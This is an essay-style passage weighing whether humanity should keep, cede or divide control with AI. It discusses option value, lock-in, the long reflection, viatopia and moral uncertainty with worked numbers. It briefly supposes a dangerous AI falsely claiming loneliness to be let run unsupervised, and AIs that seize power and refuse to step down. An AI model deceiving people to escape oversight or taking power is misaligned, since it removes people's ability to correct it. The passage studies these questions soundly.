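In his essay *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024), Carlsmith asks how people should approach a new kind of mind that may be both precious and deadly. He discusses Timothy Treadwell, who loved Alaska's grizzly bears and spent thirteen summers among them. In 2003 a bear killed him and his girlfriend, Amie Huguenard. Carlsmith doesn't want people to repeat Treadwell's mistake, but he also doesn't want fear to stop them from being curious and gentle.

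Carlsmith goes further in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), which is named after an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. He argues that we should be nicer than Clippy in how we treat those with different values, and not only in how we use spare resources. People have long lived beside neighbours whose religion or way of life they think worthless, and they manage it by respecting one another's boundaries. On this view, the most alarming thing about Clippy is that it kills people and takes their things. If an AI made paperclips on its own land and kept its promises, he would say that people could think its life pointless but would have no right to destroy it.

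But laws and police usually support tolerance between neighbours, and they might not constrain a superintelligence. Without them, restraint towards a party that is preparing to attack can be reckless and may harm other people. Treadwell chose to take his risk, but a company that gave a dangerous AI more freedom out of kindness would be risking everyone else's lives too. If people wrongly confine a harmless AI, they can release it later and try to make amends, but if they wrongly free a dangerous one, there may be nobody left to correct the mistake.

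This is a strong reason for caution, but people could repeat it every year and never release anyone. In 1820 Thomas Jefferson compared American slavery to holding a wolf by the ear, because he thought slaveholders could neither keep their grip nor safely let go. He wrote that justice was in one scale and self-preservation in the other. When Britain freed the slaves in its Caribbean colonies in the 1830s, the massacre that planters had predicted didn't happen. The comparison with AI has limits, since the freed people wanted much the same things as everyone else, and an AI might not. But it shows why those who hold power shouldn't be the only ones to judge whether giving some up is safe.

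Developers can treat an AI kindly in some ways without giving up much. They can store its weights instead of deleting them, let it refuse tasks it seems to find distressing, and keep the promises they make to it. None of this gives the AI any more access to weapons, money or computer networks. Letting an AI run unsupervised because it says it is lonely is riskier, since a dangerous AI would have every reason to say the same.

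## Choosing while the right goal is in doubt

A person may be unsure whether self-government matters more than total wellbeing, and may expect to be just as unsure when governments and AI companies act. She still has to support some policy.

### Keeping the choice open

According to the *option-value argument*, people should keep control while there is still something important to learn, even if giving it up looks slightly better today, because they can still give it up later but may never get it back once they do.

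Economists developed this reasoning for cases such as damming a canyon, where a government can always build next year but can't restore what it has flooded. *Metis AI* (2026) summarises two classic results. Arrow and Fisher found in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its effects are uncertain, the ability to choose differently later has a value of its own. Dixit and Pindyck compared an irreversible commitment to exercising a financial option. Committing gives up the freedom to wait, so the project's expected return must be well above its cost.

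Suppose permanent human rule is worth 50 points. AI rule is worth 100 if it goes well and nothing if it goes badly, and the chance that it goes well is 60 per cent. If people had to decide once and for all, they should cede control, because the expected value is 0.6 × 100, or 60, which is more than 50. But suppose they can keep control for fifty years, find out how AI rule would go, and then choose. They would cede control in the good case and keep it in the bad one, for an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50, or 80. If the delay reduces that by 5 points, waiting is worth 75, still well above the 60 from ceding control now.

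People are unlikely to find out for certain. If their studies give the right answer with probability *a*, whichever answer is right, waiting is worth 30 + 50*a* points, minus 5 for the delay. When *a* is 80 per cent, the total is 65 points, so waiting is still the better choice. At 70 per cent it is 60, which is no better than ceding control immediately. Fifty years of tests might well show that reliably whether an AI is honest, but they seem less likely to show whether self-government matters more than happiness.

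### What delay costs

The 5 points stand for whatever people lose by waiting. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how large that loss could be for someone who counts every possible future life. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars. An advanced civilisation might get 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and simulating a human mind might take 10¹⁷ operations per second. The supercluster could then support 10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷, or 10³⁸, minds at once. If each mind lives for about a century, every century of delay means the loss of 10³⁸ lives, which Bostrom puts at roughly 10²⁹ a second. Even if only biological humans count, and each star supports ten billion of them, the loss is more than ten trillion lives a second.

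Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, although his argument may seem to favor hurrying. His reason is that galaxies last for billions of years. If the future produces value at a steady rate for a billion years, a delay of *d* years loses *d*/10⁹ of the total, while one extra percentage point of risk loses 1/100 of it. A delay would have to last 10 million years to lose as much as that percentage point. A fifty-year delay loses one part in 20 million, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.000005 percentage points.

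Someone who counts only existing people can't be so patient, because many of those people would die during the wait. Bostrom's later paper on timing works this out in detail. Even for someone who counts everyone, waiting can be dangerous. If wars and engineered diseases have a 0.1 per cent chance each year of ending civilisation, fifty years of waiting carries a risk of nearly 5 per cent. To be worthwhile, the wait would then have to reduce the risk from AI by about 5 percentage points, rather than a few millionths of a point.

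The arithmetic also doesn't favour humans as such, since AIs with good lives could fill the universe too.

### When humans close off the choice

The option is valuable only if the people who hold it later are able and willing to use it well. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* makes this point against the argument that humanity should carry on even if its future might be terrible, because it can always choose extinction later. People in a terrible future would probably lack the power or the will to stop it, since otherwise the future wouldn't be so terrible. The essay quotes Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who expect most future suffering to come from indifferent or malicious rulers, who would make worse decisions than we would now.

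The same problem can reverse the result of the two-stage example. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that a few people seize power during the fifty years and lock in a future worth nothing, and that ceding control now would prevent this. Waiting is then worth 0.75 × 80 − 5, or 55 points, less than the 60 from ceding control immediately. Waiting is the worse choice whenever the chance of a seizure is above about 19 per cent.

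AI could make human rule much more durable than ever before. Dictators die, and their supporters' loyalty can waver. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a regime could use AI for surveillance and lie detection, store its values in AI systems that would preserve them unchanged, and make commitments that nobody could later undo. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) adds that a short period of entrenched power can turn into a longer one, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity." For example, rulers who could hold on for ten years might use that time to develop technology that kept them in power for another thirty.

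In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill guesses that the expected variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of the fall to come from things other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists some candidates, including AI-enforced institutions, the settlement of space and the first immortal beings. These are one philosopher's estimates, but if they are roughly right, preventing extinction and keeping AIs out of power would avoid less than half of the expected fall. The option-value argument therefore supports limits on what human rulers can make permanent as well as limits on AI.

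### Taking authority back

The argument also assumes that people would find it hard to recover control once they had ceded it. Let *v* be the chance that they could recover it if AI rule went badly. In the two-stage example, ceding control now is worth 60 + 0.4 × 50 × *v*, or 60 + 20*v*, points. That is more than the 75 points from waiting if *v* is above 75 per cent, so ceding control now would be the better choice if people had a reliable way to take it back.

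AIs might even return authority unasked. They might decide that the handover lacked broad consent, or that people agreed to it because they overestimated some danger. They might have taken charge only to stop a misaligned rival, and have no reason to stay once they succeeded. Or doing more might require them to become so capable that they could no longer be sure they would behave well. But *v* applies only when AI rule has gone badly, and AIs that rule badly are the least likely to step down. So we learn little about *v* from evidence that good AIs would return power.

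People would also need to be able to govern again. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that once the capacity of human institutions falls below a critical threshold, anyone trying to restore it has to compete for investment with highly efficient AI systems. Nobody knows where such a threshold lies. If it were half of today's capacity, and capacity shrank by 5 per cent a year as skills went unused, institutions would reach it in about 14 years.

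Keeping parliaments and ministries open wouldn't prevent this. After a handover, officials might spend their days commenting on AI proposals and explaining what people want. This work is useful, but it doesn't teach anyone to think of the options, choose between them in a crisis and see the decision through. People learn to judge difficult work largely by doing it, so the officials' comments would also get worse over time, though they might still sound competent. If the AI governed well, the problem would be worse, because no failures would reveal the loss and paying people to practise would look like a waste of money.

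Even officials who never formally cede control can lose their skills if they accept whatever an AI suggests. After fifty years of waiting, people might then be unable to make the choice they had postponed. Airlines have pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators even though engines rarely fail. Governments could likewise have officials draft a budget or manage a mock epidemic without AI every year, and compare the results with those of earlier years.

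### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill think that humanity should take a very long time over its largest decisions. The Global Priorities Institute, quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), defines their idea of a *long reflection* as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation would work out what is ultimately valuable before taking an irreversible step such as spreading to the stars. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe, then undertake this reflection, and only then try to achieve its potential.

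In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker (2020) objects that people can't postpone every major choice until after the long reflection. Ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, and thinking well enough might require people to enhance their own minds. People should examine both choices during the reflection, before making either. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions a broader version of this objection. If reducing risk and keeping moral options open constantly conflict, it may make no sense to finish one before starting the other.

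Stocker also doubts that a long reflection could last. Ten thousand years is about 500 generations, and whoever broke the agreement first might get the galaxy. If the chance of someone breaking it were 0.1 per cent each year, it would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. An authoritarian government might be able to enforce it, but creating one is another choice that people would want to think about first. Stocker adds that there may be no final answer to find, since no city could have had all the different virtues of both Athens and Sparta.

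People who had put off change for centuries might also come to like things that way, and the reflection would then itself become a lock-in. The economist Robin Hanson has criticized the proposal, but Ord says Hanson attacks a straw man. Ord and MacAskill would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or settling the galaxy, and people could keep developing narrower and safer tools. This answers the worry about a frozen society fairly well, but it doesn't show how anyone could, for thousands of years, stop every country from building superintelligence.

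Ord was replying to *The Long (Self-)Correction* (Dai, 2026), which argues that humanity's flaws are a bigger problem than a lack of time to think. Dai thinks people are bad at philosophy without realising it, easy to manipulate, and more concerned with status than they admit. He fears that they would misuse even AIs that sincerely helped them think. He hopes that the slow and rather mysterious moral progress of the past can continue if nobody gains the power to derail it permanently. Ord is sympathetic and sees their proposals as parts of the same project. But he would remove the immediate dangers first, while Dai thinks humanity can't be secure until it has corrected most of its flaws, because overconfidence might lead it to stop reflecting too early.

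One commenter adds that a person's conclusions may depend on the order in which she learns things. Someone who read world history before philosophy might end up with different values from someone who did the reverse, even if both read the same books. If so, people who reflect longer won't necessarily agree more.

### A place to stop on the way

MacAskill has since proposed a more general goal. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines a *viatopia* as a halfway stage that puts society on course for one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. A teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do can still see that an education would help. A society could likewise seek wealth, scientific knowledge, very low risks of catastrophe and good ways of settling disputes. It would also keep many futures possible and try to make better arguments win over time.

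The long reflection is one possible viatopia, but Ord wants it to happen before anyone builds superintelligence, while MacAskill proposes viatopia as a goal for the transition to it. Viatopia is therefore more relevant if nobody can stop the technology. It is also less demanding than a utopia, since people who disagree about the ideal society may still agree on avoiding war.

MacAskill calls his list provisional, and its items can conflict. He wants viatopian institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, but he also wants to keep options open, and a constitution that nobody can change rules out some of them. The list doesn't settle whether humans or AIs should govern. An AI government that encouraged debate and would step down when asked might satisfy it better than a human government that censored its critics.

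### Weighing theories and letting them bargain

People may have to choose before they finish reflecting. The simplest rule is to follow whichever moral theory seems most likely to be true, but Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, show that it can fail badly. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that some form of utilitarianism is right, split equally among ten versions, and 10 per cent sure that you should care only about yourself. Each version of utilitarianism gets only 9 per cent, so following the rule would make you selfish.

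A better rule is to score each option under each theory, then average each option's scores, weighting them by how likely each theory is. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend this approach in their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). The table applies the rule to an invented person. Under divided control, people govern the Earth and its surroundings while AIs govern distant space.

| What matters most | Probability | Keep control | Cede control | Divide control |
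|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-government | 60% | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| The welfare of people now alive | 20% | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Total value | 20% | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Weighted average | | 7.2 | 3.4 | 7.8 |

If she can only keep or cede control, she should keep it. But far more could be at stake under the total-value theory, perhaps based on the figure of 10²⁹ lives a second in *Astronomical Waste*. If the theory's scores count ten times as much, keeping control gets 9 points and ceding it gets 21.4, but dividing control still does best, with 24. If they count more than 23 times as much, ceding all control does best, even though she thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that the theory is true.

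Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*. Newberry and Ord give the example of a theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a person. Such a theory could dominate your decisions even if you thought it almost certainly false. There is also no agreed way to compare scores between theories. You could rescale the scores to give every theory equal influence, but there are several ways to do that, and they can lead to different choices.

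The other rule is to imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. Bostrom (2009) published an early sketch of the idea, which he was developing with Ord. In the example, self-government has 60 delegates and the other two theories have 20 each. If the delegates voted on keeping or ceding control, those for self-government would win 60 to 40 and have no reason to bargain. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates negotiate as if a lottery would decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes.

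A lottery with a 60 per cent chance of keeping control and a 40 per cent chance of ceding it is worth 6 points to the self-government delegates, 5.8 to the delegates for people now alive and 4.6 to the total-value delegates. Dividing control is worth 8, 6 and 9 points to them, so they should all vote for it. The delegates vote expecting a lottery, but the option with the most votes wins outright. Misleading them harms no one, because they are imaginary. Multiplying the total-value scores by a million would not change the result, because that theory would still have only 20 delegates.

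Newberry and Ord think a parliament can also find compromises that averaging misses. Suppose two theories are equally likely, each gives its own favourite option 10 points and the other's favourite 1, and both give a compromise 5. Either favourite averages 5.5, so the averaging rule rejects the compromise. But the delegates would reject it too unless they disliked gambling, since an even lottery between the favourites also gives each side an expected score of 5.5.

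A parliament's majority preferences can also be circular. Suppose three equally likely theories rank three options in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so a majority would prefer a different option whichever one the parliament chooses.

Delegates can trade if the parliament takes several decisions together. The total-value delegates lose almost nothing from a fifty-year delay itself, so they could accept one in return for a larger share of distant space. The delegates for people now alive might accept the delay too if the others agreed to spend heavily on medical AI in the meantime. But Newberry and Ord point out that the more decisions the parliament takes at once, the harder it is for a real person to work out what it would decide.
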